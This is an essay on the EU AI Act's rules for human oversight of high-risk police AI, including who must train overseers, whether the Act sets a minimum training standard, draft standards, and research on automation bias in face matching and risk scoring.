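Arguably, Article 26(3) only preserves a freedom and creates no duty, and Article 26(1) requires only "appropriate" measures. A police force therefore has some room in how it arranges the review. It could probably use an inspector instead of a sergeant, or have the review done from another building, but neither provision justifies having no review at all.

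*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) offers a more ambitious reading of Article 26(1). It concerns AI agents that act too quickly for anyone to correct them in time, so people have to set limits before the system runs, then inspect the results and revise the limits. The paper tentatively argues that this work could fall under Article 26 and become the deployer's obligation, while the provider would still have to design the system for effective oversight. This argument depends on the same link between the deployer's duty and the instructions.

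No court has ruled on this, because Article 26 does not yet apply to Annex III systems. In the meantime, a force would be wise to treat the provider's measures as binding and to get the vendor's written agreement before departing from them. If following the instructions might create a risk covered by Article 79(1), Article 26(5) requires the force to suspend use and inform the market surveillance authority and the vendor or distributor.

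Part of the criticism still holds even if deployers are bound. If the vendor writes only "ensure appropriate human oversight", the force has nothing specific to carry out. A vendor may also protect itself by demanding more checks than any control room could staff. A force can deal with both problems most easily before it signs the contract, while it can still ask for different instructions or buy something else.

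### Who has to guard against automation bias?

Article 14(4)(b) requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but Article 26 does not mention it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that only providers have this explicit duty, and attribute this to the Act's roots in product safety law, which focuses on whoever makes the product.

They think this division fits poorly with the psychological research. The provider controls the system's design, interface and instructions, so the vendor of the control room tool can put a warning on the screen. But studies also link automation bias to workload, tiredness, training, accountability and the social environment. Most of these are up to the deployer, which decides, for example, how long the night shift is.

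Article 9(3) further limits the provider's risk management duties to risks that it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If automation bias were solely the provider's responsibility, no one would have a duty under these articles to act when an exhausted officer accepts every score.

Laux and Ruschemeier therefore look for a deployer's duty in Article 26(2). They argue that what counts as "necessary" competence, training and support depends on what Article 14 expects overseers to be able to do. On this reading, deployers must plausibly also make overseers aware of automation bias, to the extent that deployers control its causes. A deployer could object that the legislators named automation bias in Article 14 but not in Article 26. But the training has to be necessary for some purpose, and the list in Article 14(4) is the obvious place to find it.

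If the vendor's instructions call for training on automation bias or regular breaks from the screen, Article 26(1) requires the force to follow them, whether or not Article 26(2) separately requires those measures.

Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will merely notify overseers that the bias exists. They argue that this is not enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They also warn that a provider could design its system so cautiously that overseers distrust good output, which would harm the deployer and the people affected. In the control room, for example, an officer who raises every low score sends patrols to callers who do not urgently need them and leaves fewer for those who do.

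### Oversight training is not the same as AI literacy

Forces already have to address AI training under Article 4, but a general AI course does not also satisfy Article 26(2). Assuming that it does is a more serious mistake since the 2026 amendment, which weakened Article 4 and left Article 26(2) unchanged. The table compares the old Article 4, from Mishcon de Reya's *Article 4 AI literacy*, with the new version on artificialintelligenceact.eu and with Article 26(2).

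| | Article 4 before 27 July 2026 | Article 4 now | Article 26(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which systems? | All AI systems | All AI systems | High-risk systems |
| Which people? | Staff and others who operate or use AI on the organisation's behalf | The same | Overseers |
| What must the organisation do? | Take measures to ensure AI literacy "to their best extent" | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy | Assign oversight to suitable people and support them |
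| What level must they reach? | "Sufficient" | No specific level that the organisation has to guarantee | "Necessary" |

Even under the old wording, the Act gave little indication of what compliance would look like, as Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025) observed. The legislators explain in recital 8 of the amendment that a strict duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy did not suit every kind of organisation and added to the burden on smaller companies in particular. The new Article 4 gives more of the work to the Commission and the member states, which must support organisations' efforts. The Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply.

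None of this lowers the requirements for overseers. The new sentence about not guaranteeing a specific level of literacy refers to "This obligation", meaning the literacy duty in Article 4. The amending regulation changes Articles 25 and 27, but not Article 26. The proposal was already described on IPEX, a site where EU parliaments exchange documents, with the note that "training obligations for high-risk deployers remain".

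Article 26(2) limits whom a force may choose for a particular job, which is different from Article 4's requirement to make an effort on AI literacy for staff in general. This difference counters the one argument that Recital 91 gives a force for a lower standard. The recital lists an adequate level of AI literacy as part of an overseer's competence, and a force might say that it no longer has to guarantee any level of literacy.

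The oversight and literacy duties also differ in content. Cabral (2025) argues that overseers need specialised knowledge of the system they oversee, while other staff need a more general understanding of the AI their organisation uses, including its benefits and dangers. Even before the amendment weakened the literacy duty, he expected it to demand less than the oversight duty.

Suppose the control room sends an officer on a well-designed AI course, and she finishes it still thinking that a score of 2 means the caller is safe. The force has probably done what Article 4 requires, but once Article 26(2) applies to the tool, the force may not assign her to oversee it until she understands the scores.

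## Whether the Act sets a minimum standard of training

How much must the control room officer know before she may oversee the tool that rates the danger to callers? For some jobs, EU law sets exact training requirements. A professional lorry driver must study the subjects listed in an EU directive, pass a test, hold a certificate and take 35 hours of further training every five years. Police can check at the roadside that the driver has met these requirements.

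A minimum standard, in this sense, is a set of requirements that apply to everyone who does a job and that an outsider can check without watching the person work. For people who oversee a face-search tool, it might consist of:

- a syllabus, covering for example why matches from poor images go wrong;
- a minimum number of hours;
- an entry qualification, such as two years as an investigator;
- an examination with a pass mark;
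- a certificate from a recognised body;
- an interval after which the overseer must train again.

The Act contains none of these for overseers. Article 26(2) requires "necessary" competence and training, and Article 14(5) uses almost the same words for the two people who must verify a remote biometric identification. A certificate would also mean little unless someone had first written the requirements for earning it. In a draft of its standard on certifying people, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describes certification as a way of assuring others that a person meets the requirements of a particular scheme.

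### The argument that there is a floor anyway

It does not follow that a force may train its overseers as little as it likes. Laux and Ruschemeier's reading of "necessary", which ties the word to the abilities in Article 14, supports an argument that the Act fixes a minimum result and leaves the route to the deployer:

1. A force may assign oversight only to people with the necessary competence and training.
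2. Competence is always necessary for some task, and the task here is to oversee a particular system.
3. Article 14(4) lists what people need to be able to do to oversee a high-risk system, such as interpreting its output correctly and disregarding it when it is wrong.
4. Someone who cannot do these things, where they matter for the system, lacks the necessary competence.
5. A force that assigns oversight to that person therefore breaches Article 26(2), however long she spent in a classroom.

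On this view, the Act sets the result that training must achieve but lets deployers choose how to achieve it.

In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, a Polish legal commentary, points out that no article expressly obliges deployers to have their systems overseen, so a sceptic could dispute premise 1. Read literally, Article 26(2) might only restrict whom a deployer may choose if it decides to have oversight. A force could then avoid the training duty by appointing nobody, which would be absurd. The commentary rejects this reading, partly because Article 27 requires certain deployers, when they assess a system's impact on fundamental rights, to describe how they implement human oversight. These deployers include public bodies, so the reply is particularly strong for police forces.

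Premise 3 is easier to challenge, because Article 14(4) binds providers, not deployers. A force could object that a provider's duty to design a system for human oversight does not settle what training the deployer must give. It could add that an officer who reads scores does not need to know how to shut down the server.

A force that raises the first objection would have to say what else describes the overseer's task. The second objection is fair, but it only slightly weakens the argument's conclusion. A force can divide the abilities between people, so that the officer disregards bad scores and a technician stops the system. But for each ability that matters to the system, someone on duty must still have it.

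Article 26(2) lists competence and training separately, so a police force probably should not appoint an officer without any training, even if she is gifted and has taught herself to use the tool. An hour of training might be enough for her, though.

### Can an inspector apply it?

In the worst cases, the Act does set a minimum standard of training. An inspector can ask the officer what a score of 2 means and how she would override it. If the officer doesn't know, the inspector can conclude without an official syllabus that the force has assigned oversight to the wrong person.

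The Act requires the people who oversee high-risk AI to have the "necessary" training but sets no pass mark, so borderline cases are open to dispute. Suppose two police officers review face matches, and both can explain how the tool works. In a trial with ten false matches, one officer catches nine and the other catches six. An inspector who thinks six is too few will have to justify that judgment to a police force that thinks six is enough.

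The provider's instructions for use may give the inspector a benchmark, for example by requiring reviewers to pass the provider's own test. But the standard its customers must meet then depends on how careful the provider is, and the inspector has little to enforce if the provider wrote only two vague sentences.

Two member states could also apply the same words very differently. One authority might accept a two-hour video from the vendor, while another expects forty hours and an examination. Terms in EU legislation that do not refer to national law normally have one meaning throughout the Union, so the two authorities can't both be right about what "necessary" means for the same tool and the same job. But both can carry on until someone brings a case and a national court refers it to the Court of Justice. Article 26 starts to apply to new police systems only in December 2027, so a ruling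 before 2030 would be quick.

The Act sets a minimum in that some appointments are plainly unlawful, but it does not give a standard that a training department could turn directly into a course timetable. EU data protection law similarly requires "appropriate" security measures without listing them exhaustively, and regulators and courts have worked out much of the meaning case by case. The drawback is that cases tend to arise after something has gone wrong.

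### Other EU rules are more specific

The legislators could have written more detailed competence rules, as they did elsewhere in the same Act. Article 70(3) requires the national authorities that enforce the Act to have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data and computing. The staff must also understand data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks, and know the relevant standards and laws. Member states must review these competence requirements every year.

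This is close to a syllabus with a refresher interval, although it applies to the authority's staff as a group and requires no examination. Oddly, the Act lists the subjects these staff must understand but does not do the same for the overseers they inspect.

Article 31 has a similar rule for notified bodies, the organisations that check some high-risk systems before sale. Their staff must have experience and knowledge of the relevant types of AI system, of data and computing, and of the Act's technical requirements. The rules on testing unfinished systems in real conditions are also slightly stricter than Article 26(2). Article 60(4) requires the people who oversee such a test to be "suitably qualified in the relevant field". Article 26 has no such phrase for deployers, so a force could face a clearer requirement during a six-month pilot than when it later uses the system.

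Overseers' work arguably varies more than that of inspectors and notified bodies, who do much the same work everywhere. This difference would explain why the Act has no single list of subjects for all overseers, but not why it omits any reference to a relevant field, since that wording would fit any system.

Outside the Act, the Court of Justice has set requirements for human review in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), a June 2022 judgment on air passenger data. Each member state has a unit that automatically compares airline bookings with databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A person must review every match before the unit passes it on. The Court noted that the error rate was substantial, with at least five out of six people flagged by the automated checks in 2018 and 2019 turning out on review to be false matches.

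The Court held that states must give reviewers clear and precise rules. The unit must set objective criteria for checking that a match is correct and that the automated processing has not discriminated. It must document the review, and the reviewer's result must take precedence over the machine's. These requirements cover how to review, and the Court prescribed no course or examination for the reviewers. Still, they are easier to inspect than "necessary competence", because an inspector can ask to see the criteria and check whether the staff follow them.

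The judgment also shows a limit to what training can achieve. The Court ruled out self-learning AI that changes the assessment criteria without human intervention, partly because it could make the individual review redundant. More training will not help a reviewer if nobody can find out why a program flagged a passenger.

The Court based its reasoning on the rights to privacy, data protection and non-discrimination, which also matter when police use AI. But the case concerned the mass screening of passengers, and the Court has not applied the same requirements to a search for a single suspect, such as a burglar. A police force that writes down its review criteria anyway will be in a better position if the Court later extends those requirements to such searches.

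The Prüm II Regulation of 2024, on data exchange between European police forces, is closer to everyday face searching. A force can search another country's police photographs and receive a list of likely candidates. Before the other country sends the person's identity data, a qualified member of staff in the searching country must confirm the match manually. The word "qualified" suggests that not every detective may do this. But the Regulation sets no minimum hours of training and no examination, so an inspector faces much the same difficulty as under the AI Act.

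EU rules on training border guards come much closer to a minimum standard. Under the 2019 regulation on the European Border and Coast Guard, Frontex, the EU's border agency, draws up common core curricula, which member states must integrate into their national training. The Schengen Borders Code also requires border guards to be specialised and properly trained professionals. Police training in general has no equivalent. The border guard rules show that the EU can set common content while national academies still do the teaching, so it chose not to set a syllabus for overseers.

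### The case for leaving it open

That choice is reasonable because overseers of different systems need to learn different things. An officer who reviews face matches has to learn to compare ears and hairlines in poorly lit images. Someone who oversees speech analysis in asylum cases has to know that dialects cross borders. A single course for both would be very long or teach each of them very little.

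Fixed courses also go out of date. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened to a draft cybersecurity standard. Researchers published surveys of how attackers can exploit AI agents only after the drafting cycle, so the working documents of January 2026 did not reflect them. Legislation is not much faster. The 2026 amendment took eight months from proposal to entry into force, even with a deadline approaching. A syllabus written into the Act could easily describe tools that forces had already stopped using.

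A formal standard can also do harm, because once every officer has the certificate, a force may see no reason to check whether they can do the job. Under the result-based minimum, an inspector can at least still check this.

These points are convincing arguments against a fixed course, but not against fixed procedures. The legislators could have required each force to write a syllabus for each system, test overseers before their first shift and retrain them after a significant update. None of these requirements depends on how face matching works in a given year. Lorries also differ and change, yet their drivers have a common test and a refresher interval. The absence of any duty to test overseers is therefore much harder to defend than the open wording on the content of their training.

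### Where a common standard could still come from

Three documents could make the duty more specific without another change to the Act.

| Possible source | Position in early December 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Commission guidelines on Article 26 | Article 96 requires them but sets no deadline; apparently not yet published | No one, though states must consider them when they set penalties |
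| AI Board recommendations on AI literacy | Article 4(3) requires them but sets no deadline; apparently not yet adopted | No one; they are meant to support the Commission and member states |
| European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3 | Draft; public comment in Germany ended on 7 October | No one directly; providers may choose to follow it |

The guidelines are the most promising because they would cover the deployer's own duties. Before the 2026 amendment, Article 96 did not list Article 26 as a subject for guidelines. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers are still to come.

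The amended text reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu sets no deadline for the Commission's guidance on Article 26, though it gives the Commission until 1 August 2027 for guidelines on overlaps with product safety law and until 2 September 2027 for guidance on monitoring systems after sale. The missing deadline is a concern because even the classification guidelines, which had one, were late. A force that waits for guidance before designing a course may still be waiting in December 2027.

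The guidelines will not be binding, but they could still have real influence. Article 99(1) requires member states to take them into account in their rules on penalties. If the Commission wrote that overseers of face-search tools should pass a practical test, a police force without one would have to explain why. The Commission must also pay particular attention to the needs of local public authorities when it writes the guidelines, so it may recommend something that a small municipal force can afford.

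The AI Board, made up of member state representatives, is less likely to help. Its recommendations will set common objectives for AI literacy under Article 4, which is a different and weaker duty. Recital 8 of the amendment suggests that the Commission and member states could draw on two European frameworks, one for citizens' digital skills and one for AI literacy in primary and secondary schools. Neither seems designed to train detectives. The recommendations might still help to explain how much AI literacy overseers should have under Recital 91.

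### What the draft standard can do

Technical standards can have legal effects even though private organisations write them. At the Commission's request, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting standards for high-risk AI. If the Commission approves a standard and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity").

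A police force that follows the standard on human oversight will not get this benefit for its training. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that its request for standards covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43, which leaves out Article 26. The 2026 amendment tells the Commission to request standards that also cover deployers' obligations, but only to help organisations comply with the Act and EU product safety law together. Such standards are of little use for a typical police tool, which is high-risk because of Annex III.

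The draft standard on human oversight has changed number. Until early 2026, prEN 18229-1 was to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a stopgap from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, until standards exist, still refers to that number. In May 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) appeared with the narrower title "Part 1: Logging". Human oversight is now in Part 3, prEN 18229-3, which DIN, the German standards institute, published as a draft on 7 August.

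The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists several topics relevant to police trainers: awareness of automation bias, testing for it, training material for overseers, and the competence of people who manually review biometric identifications. But the clause on reviewers' competence is less than a page long, since it and the next chapter both begin on page 26, so it is unlikely to contain a full syllabus. According to DIN, the draft is written mainly for organisations that market AI systems or put them into service.

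The standard could still affect police forces indirectly. In February 2026, when the draft still had its old number, VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported that the standard would contain guidance on what to put in the instructions for use, including competency requirements for the deployer's overseers. VDE is a German association for electrical engineering and information technology. If the final version keeps this guidance, a vendor that follows the voluntary standard will state in its instructions what a reviewer must be able to do. The force must follow those instructions, so the requirements would be binding on it, though their details could differ between vendors.

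A standard for the overseers themselves is also possible. CEN-CENELEC's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025) is a draft covering the competence needed for a single occupation, with publication planned for July 2027. No comparable European project for overseers seems to exist. The international draft in DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) offers guidance on oversight more generally.

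The timing of prEN 18229-3 is uncertain. Nannini and colleagues report that CEN and CENELEC have allowed six of their most delayed drafts to go straight to publication after a positive vote, with a target of the last quarter of 2026. The Commission must still assess a published standard before that standard can create a presumption of conformity.

### Who gets to write it?

If a technical standard ends up defining competence for people who review face matches, it matters who drafted it. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committees' minutes. The Commission had told the group earlier that it did not receive the minutes directly and held no documents showing whom the experts worked for.

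In her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she stressed that the procedures for writing such standards should be transparent, and suggested several ways the Commission could encourage this.

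The finding clears the Commission but does little to make the drafts easier to follow. The working drafts are confidential, and DIN charges at least €105.20 for the published draft on human oversight. A defence lawyer may therefore have to pay to find out what a reviewer should have been able to do.

The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it checks whether a standard meets the legal requirements, but that if the standard meets them, it has no power to interfere with the technical content. A clause that requires very little of reviewers might pass that check. After the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object that the standard does not fully satisfy the law, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference. A ministry that cares about how police reviewers are trained would do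 better to send someone to its national standards committee before publication.

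## Designing the training, and the evidence on what works

There is no official syllabus, so a police force has to write its own course, or buy one and check that it fits. Suppose a sergeant in the training department has to do this for two high-risk tools her force is preparing to use: the control room's danger score, and a face-search tool that compares a CCTV still with custody photographs and shows the eight most similar faces. She has the vendors' instructions for use, the five abilities in Article 14(4) and one training day per officer. She needs to choose carefully what to teach, because some courses that agencies routinely use make no measurable difference.

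### From legal abilities to lessons

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how EU bodies such as Europol handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists what operators should learn at a minimum: how the system works, what its limits are, examples of its failures, the steps they must carry out, the controls they can use, and the aim of their task. If the task has no objectively right answer, they also need criteria for a good decision. The table applies this list to the abilities in Article 14(4).

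| Ability in Article 14(4) | What the officer learns | Possible exercise with the face-search tool |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor the system | How often it errs, and which images defeat it | Predict which of twenty CCTV stills will give a useful result, then run them |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Why a plausible result discourages further checking | Write down the burglar's features before opening the list |
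| (c) Interpret the output | What the similarity score measures | Review a list in which the top-scoring face belongs to the wrong man |
| (d) Disregard or override the output | When to reject a result, and how to record it | Reject a whole list and defend the decision to a supervisor |
| (e) Intervene or stop the system | Whom to call, and how to continue by hand | Finish a case after the instructor has switched the tool off |

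Error rates make a good first lesson, because officers can easily misread a vendor's figure. Suppose that when the wanted person is in the database, the tool includes him among its eight faces 90% of the time. Many burglars are not in the database, because the police have never photographed them. If the force runs 100 searches and the burglar is in the database in 40 of them, the tool finds him in 36. In the other 64, all eight faces belong to people who did not commit the burglary. An officer who misread the 90% figure might expect 90 of the 100 lists to include the burglar.

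Officers therefore need to know before their first shift that rejecting all eight faces is often the right answer. The vendor cannot supply the figure of 40 because it depends on the force's own records. The sergeant could estimate it from solved cases, but her estimate would probably be too high, since burglars with a record are easier to catch.

Training should also explain the similarity score. It is the software's measure of how alike two images are, so a score of 0.87 does not mean an 87% chance that they show the same person. A lookalike can score higher than the burglar if the burglar's custody photograph is old.

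The vendor's instructions should list known conditions in which the tool fails, and the course can add conditions in which people fail, such as when they compare children's faces. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, asked 36 students to find a person in lists of eight passport photographs. The students were right on 45.1% of the lists for adults but only 39.0% for children, even though the children's photographs were taken closer together in time. A detective looking for a fourteen-year-old in three-year-old custody photographs should know that mistakes are more likely with children.

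To counter over-reliance, the EDPS suggests that operators, if they have time, record their own decision before they see the system's. This is easy with a face search. In the control room, it depends on whether the vendor has built a screen that hides the score at first.

The EDPS also recommends showing operators cases in which the system was wrong, since research has found that experiencing failures during training can reduce automation bias. But seeing errors may also lead operators to trust the system too little. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority, describes forecasting experiments in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to prefer human forecasts, even though these were wrong up to twice as often.

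A course made up entirely of failures could therefore teach officers to ignore a good tool. An officer who rejects every list avoids accusing the wrong person but also fails to find the burglar, so it seems better to mix failures with correct results and count both wrong results accepted and correct results rejected.

The last lesson is how to record and defend an override. A usable record includes what the system returned, what the officer noticed that contradicted it, and what they did instead. The EDPS mentions that operators may have to explain why they rejected an output. A force could also ask for one line when an officer accepts an output, so that accepting is not the quicker option for someone who is tired.

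The sergeant can then play an inspector who asks why a patrol went to a caller with a score of 2. A good answer gives information the tool did not have, such as "She stopped talking when a man came into the room," whereas "I had a bad feeling" is weak.

### Who needs which training

An initial course covers what applies to all the force's systems: the overseer's legal role, automation bias, base rates like the 40 burglars in 100, and how to record decisions. System-specific training covers one tool in one job. An officer who moves from the control room to face searches can skip the initial course but needs system-specific training for the new job. Refresher training reminds officers of what they have forgotten and covers changes to the tool.

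The Act requires training only for overseers and does not divide it up in this way. The table is one workable arrangement.

| Person | Initial course | System-specific training | Refresher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer who reads the results | Yes | Yes, including temporary cover | After a significant update, a long absence or a serious error, and otherwise at a fixed interval |
| Supervisor of several such officers | Yes | Yes, with extra practice in spotting patterns and stopping the system | The same |
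| Second reviewer of a face match | Yes | Yes, with practice in judging without seeing the first reviewer's answer | The same |
| Instructor | Yes | Yes, preferably from the vendor | Whenever the vendor changes the instructions |
| Senior manager | Short version | What an override is for and what it costs | Regular briefing |
| Staff who do not oversee the system | General AI literacy | No | As the force sees fit |

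Senior managers are on the list because they can stop other staff from applying their training. The EDPS describes a Polish system that sorted job seekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but some local managers discouraged or even prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Even a well-trained adviser in such an office could have recognised a wrong category and still left it unchanged.

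The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, includes mandatory induction training for users, a refresher on oversight for top management, and a review of the oversight procedure whenever the system changes, because an update can make earlier training obsolete. For example, the danger-scoring tool might treat an unanswered question as a "no" until March and as "unknown" afterwards. Anyone trained in January would then misread scores based on half-completed forms, even though their certificate would still be valid.

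### Where the EDPS goes further than the Act

The EDPS recommends induction, exercises based on known failures and a review after updates, none of which the Act mentions. It also recommends that organisations test how well operators decide without the system. An officer who can no longer grade a call unaided is poorly placed to judge whether the tool has graded it correctly.

The EDPS is also more specific than the Act, which covers working conditions with the word "support". Its checklist includes a maximum workload per shift, rest periods after high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions, and the authority to halt the system without fear of reprisal. It also includes having operators do nothing else during oversight tasks. An officer who reads a score while talking to a frightened caller cannot do this, so this item suits the supervisor better.

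The EDPS would also extend the two-person check, which the Act requires only for remote biometric identification, to any decision with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights. In its 2025 report, it describes two ways to organise the check. The second person can review the first person's decision, or both can decide separately without knowing the other's answer. Separate decisions suit face searches better, because it is hard to ignore a match that a colleague has already confirmed.

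None of this binds a police force. The EDPS wrote the checklist for EU institutions to assess themselves and states that it is not a formal compliance tool. But the sergeant can still show it to a chief who thinks a short video is enough training.

### Courses and materials from outside the force

CEPOL, the EU's agency for police training, offers courses that officers from any member state can use. On 11 March 2026, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) taught a CEPOL webinar on AI and fundamental rights. According to FRA's *Law enforcement webinar on AI fundamental rights issues*, 380 law enforcement staff attended. FRA presented the legal framework and findings from its reports on biased algorithms and on assessing high-risk AI. The webinar aimed to improve awareness of the issues and of the requirements under EU law (CEPOL, 2026).

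A webinar like this can supply part of the initial course, but not the system-specific training.

INTERPOL and UNICRI, the United Nations institute for research on crime and justice, publish a free *Toolkit for Responsible AI Innovation in Law Enforcement*. It contains principles for using AI and questionnaires that help an agency assess its readiness and the risks of a system. The sergeant could use parts of it in the initial course and in training for managers, but will need to get the error rates of their own tools from another source.

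The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, whose members include the FBI, London's Metropolitan Police and the Netherlands Forensic Institute, also has training guidelines for face comparison. The guidelines cover subjects such as facial anatomy, image quality and legal issues.

All these materials are voluntary. The vendor's own course is compulsory if the instructions for use require it.

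### Do face-comparison courses work?

*Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (Towler, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) reviewed eleven courses for staff who compare faces. Police, border, passport and intelligence agencies in Australia, Finland, the United Kingdom and the United States ran nine of them, and a biometrics company ran the other two. Every course taught facial anatomy and told trainees to compare faces feature by feature. Fewer than half mentioned that comparing unfamiliar faces is difficult, and only two referred to studies of error rates.

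The researchers then tested four of the courses. Before and after each course, trainees decided whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. A control group did the same before and after unrelated or ineffective training. Two one-hour online courses did not improve the accuracy of 60 students. A half-day course with an instructor did not improve the accuracy of 204 staff at an Australian government agency, who had done this kind of work for seven years on average.

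Afterwards, 93% of the staff who took the half-day course believed they had improved. Feedback forms are therefore almost worthless as evidence that a face-comparison course works. The false confidence could even do harm if officers who now think they are good at comparing faces spend less time on each one.

A three-day course for 32 officers and civilian staff of a UK police service did slightly better. The trainees improved to 93% on a standard test with good photographs. But on a test modelled on their real work, which paired images such as mugshots with poorer ones such as CCTV stills, they scored 72% after the course, compared with 71% for untrained students.

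The researchers tested only 32 people, and did so soon after the course, so they could not have seen benefits that come with practice. The trainees also compared pairs of photographs without any AI, so better software does not make the results out of date. Someone using a better tool would still have to compare two faces and decide.

White and colleagues tested a task closer to the overseer's job. They used real face recognition software to pick lists of eight similar faces from more than a million Australian passport photographs. Participants saw 180 of these lists for up to 18 seconds each, and half the lists contained the right person. The 24 passport officers who checked similar lists in their daily work were right 48.1% of the time, compared with 47.6% for 48 untrained people. An officer's years at the passport office made no difference to accuracy.

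Seven specialist examiners, who analyse faces in suspected fraud cases, were right 69.1% of the time. They missed the right person about as often as everyone else but picked a wrong person much less often. Avoiding wrong picks is the more valuable skill for a police force, since a wrong pick can lead to an innocent person being detained.

These error rates were measured with software that is now more than ten years old, and a tool bought in 2027 should find the right person more often. But White and colleagues point out that software makes the human task harder, because it searches a huge database for the most convincing lookalikes. A better algorithm will presumably find even more convincing ones when the burglar is not in the database.

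The study also doesn't show why the examiners did well. They may have started with more talent, or learned from years of detailed feedback and discussion with colleagues. Towler and colleagues cite an experiment in which weaker performers became more accurate after working in pairs with stronger ones. The sergeant could reasonably replace some of the anatomy slides with paired work. Feedback alone may not be enough, because all eleven courses already included exercises with feedback.

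### When officers follow the system, and when they don't

An overseer also has to decide how much weight to give the system's advice. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, tested this in an online survey of 124 Dutch police officers. The officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and chose one of two places to intercept the suspects. A mock AI system recommended one of the places. Its recommendation sometimes matched what experienced officers would expect, such as a position near the motorway after a robbery, and sometimes did not. In half the versions, the system also gave a short reason for its recommendation.

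Across 294 completed scenarios, officers trusted the advice more when it matched professional judgment. The explanations had no statistically significant effect. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers do not blindly follow AI but are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what they already think.

The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in unexplained advice was 5.26 when it matched expectations and 4.73 when it did not, so officers still had some trust in advice that went against their instincts. The analysis also left out a group that had received no AI advice, so it can't show how far the advice changed anyone's decision. The experiment did not measure whether officers catch mistakes, because neither location was objectively right.

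Even so, it reveals a gap in many courses on automation bias. A detective who already suspects a local burglar may accept the burglar's face, third on the list, because it confirms his theory. Teaching him to distrust machines will not prevent this, since he is relying on his own suspicion. It would help to have someone who does not know whom the detectives suspect make the comparison.

A study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre is larger and more recent, though it did not involve police. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to. Some had no AI advice, and others had advice from one of two systems. The researchers had built one system to be fair with regard to gender and nationality. They had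 optimised the other only for accuracy, and it favoured men and Germans.

The professionals followed the fair system and the discriminatory one equally often, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in decisions, but the professionals' own prejudices still had an effect. In later interviews, participants put their employer's interests ahead of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system.

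Nobody in this experiment received oversight training, so the results show what happens without it. They suggest an instruction to "watch out for bias" is too vague. An officer who sees one score at a time cannot notice a pattern that emerges over a thousand calls, such as the tool underrating danger to migrant women. The force has to look for such patterns in its records and then give overseers a specific warning and a rule for acting on it.

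The best-known figure on over-reliance by European police concerns VioGén, the Spanish interior ministry's system for assessing the risk to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. Officers reportedly left its score unchanged in 95% of cases. The figure comes from a 2014 publication, though writers often attribute it to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), which took it from there. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also traces it to 2014. Sanz Gallardo's *AI that suggests solutions* (2026) still uses it to describe how officers work with the system.

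The figure is more than a decade old, and the ministry reformed VioGén in 2025. According to Sanz Gallardo, the new version has no "no risk" category and requires officers to gather information about the woman's circumstances in the interview, partly to leave more room for human judgment. No override rate for the new version seems to be public. The older system weighed questionnaire answers without machine learning, so it may not have been an AI system under the Act, but its users faced the same decision as the control room officer.

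A 95% acceptance rate does not by itself prove over-reliance, because officers who think hard about every case and agree with a good score will also leave it unchanged. Identifying over-reliance requires knowing how often the score was wrong and how many of those wrong scores officers corrected. Sanz Gallardo cites reporting that the system had rated the risk as low or negligible for 55 of 247 women who were later murdered, but this figure does not show what the officers could have known at the time.

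The Dutch and Spanish findings are compatible. The Dutch officers had a clear professional expectation to compare with the advice, whereas a Spanish officer who has just filled in a long questionnaire may have no separate opinion to weigh against the score when it appears. This is another reason to have officers write down their own assessment before they see the score.

### Selection, workload and interface

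A course can teach officers what a score means, when the tool fails and how to record an override, and the instructor can question them to check that they have learned it. It is much less certain that a course can make them better at spotting a false match. No published trial seems to have tested whether oversight training helps police catch the errors of a current AI system.

For face searches, choosing the right people probably matters more than a short course. Individual accuracy in the 2015 passport study ranged from 20% to 85%. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), officers compared photographs with the people standing in front of them and wrongly accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" ones. Some officers did very well, but their performance was unrelated to their experience or training.

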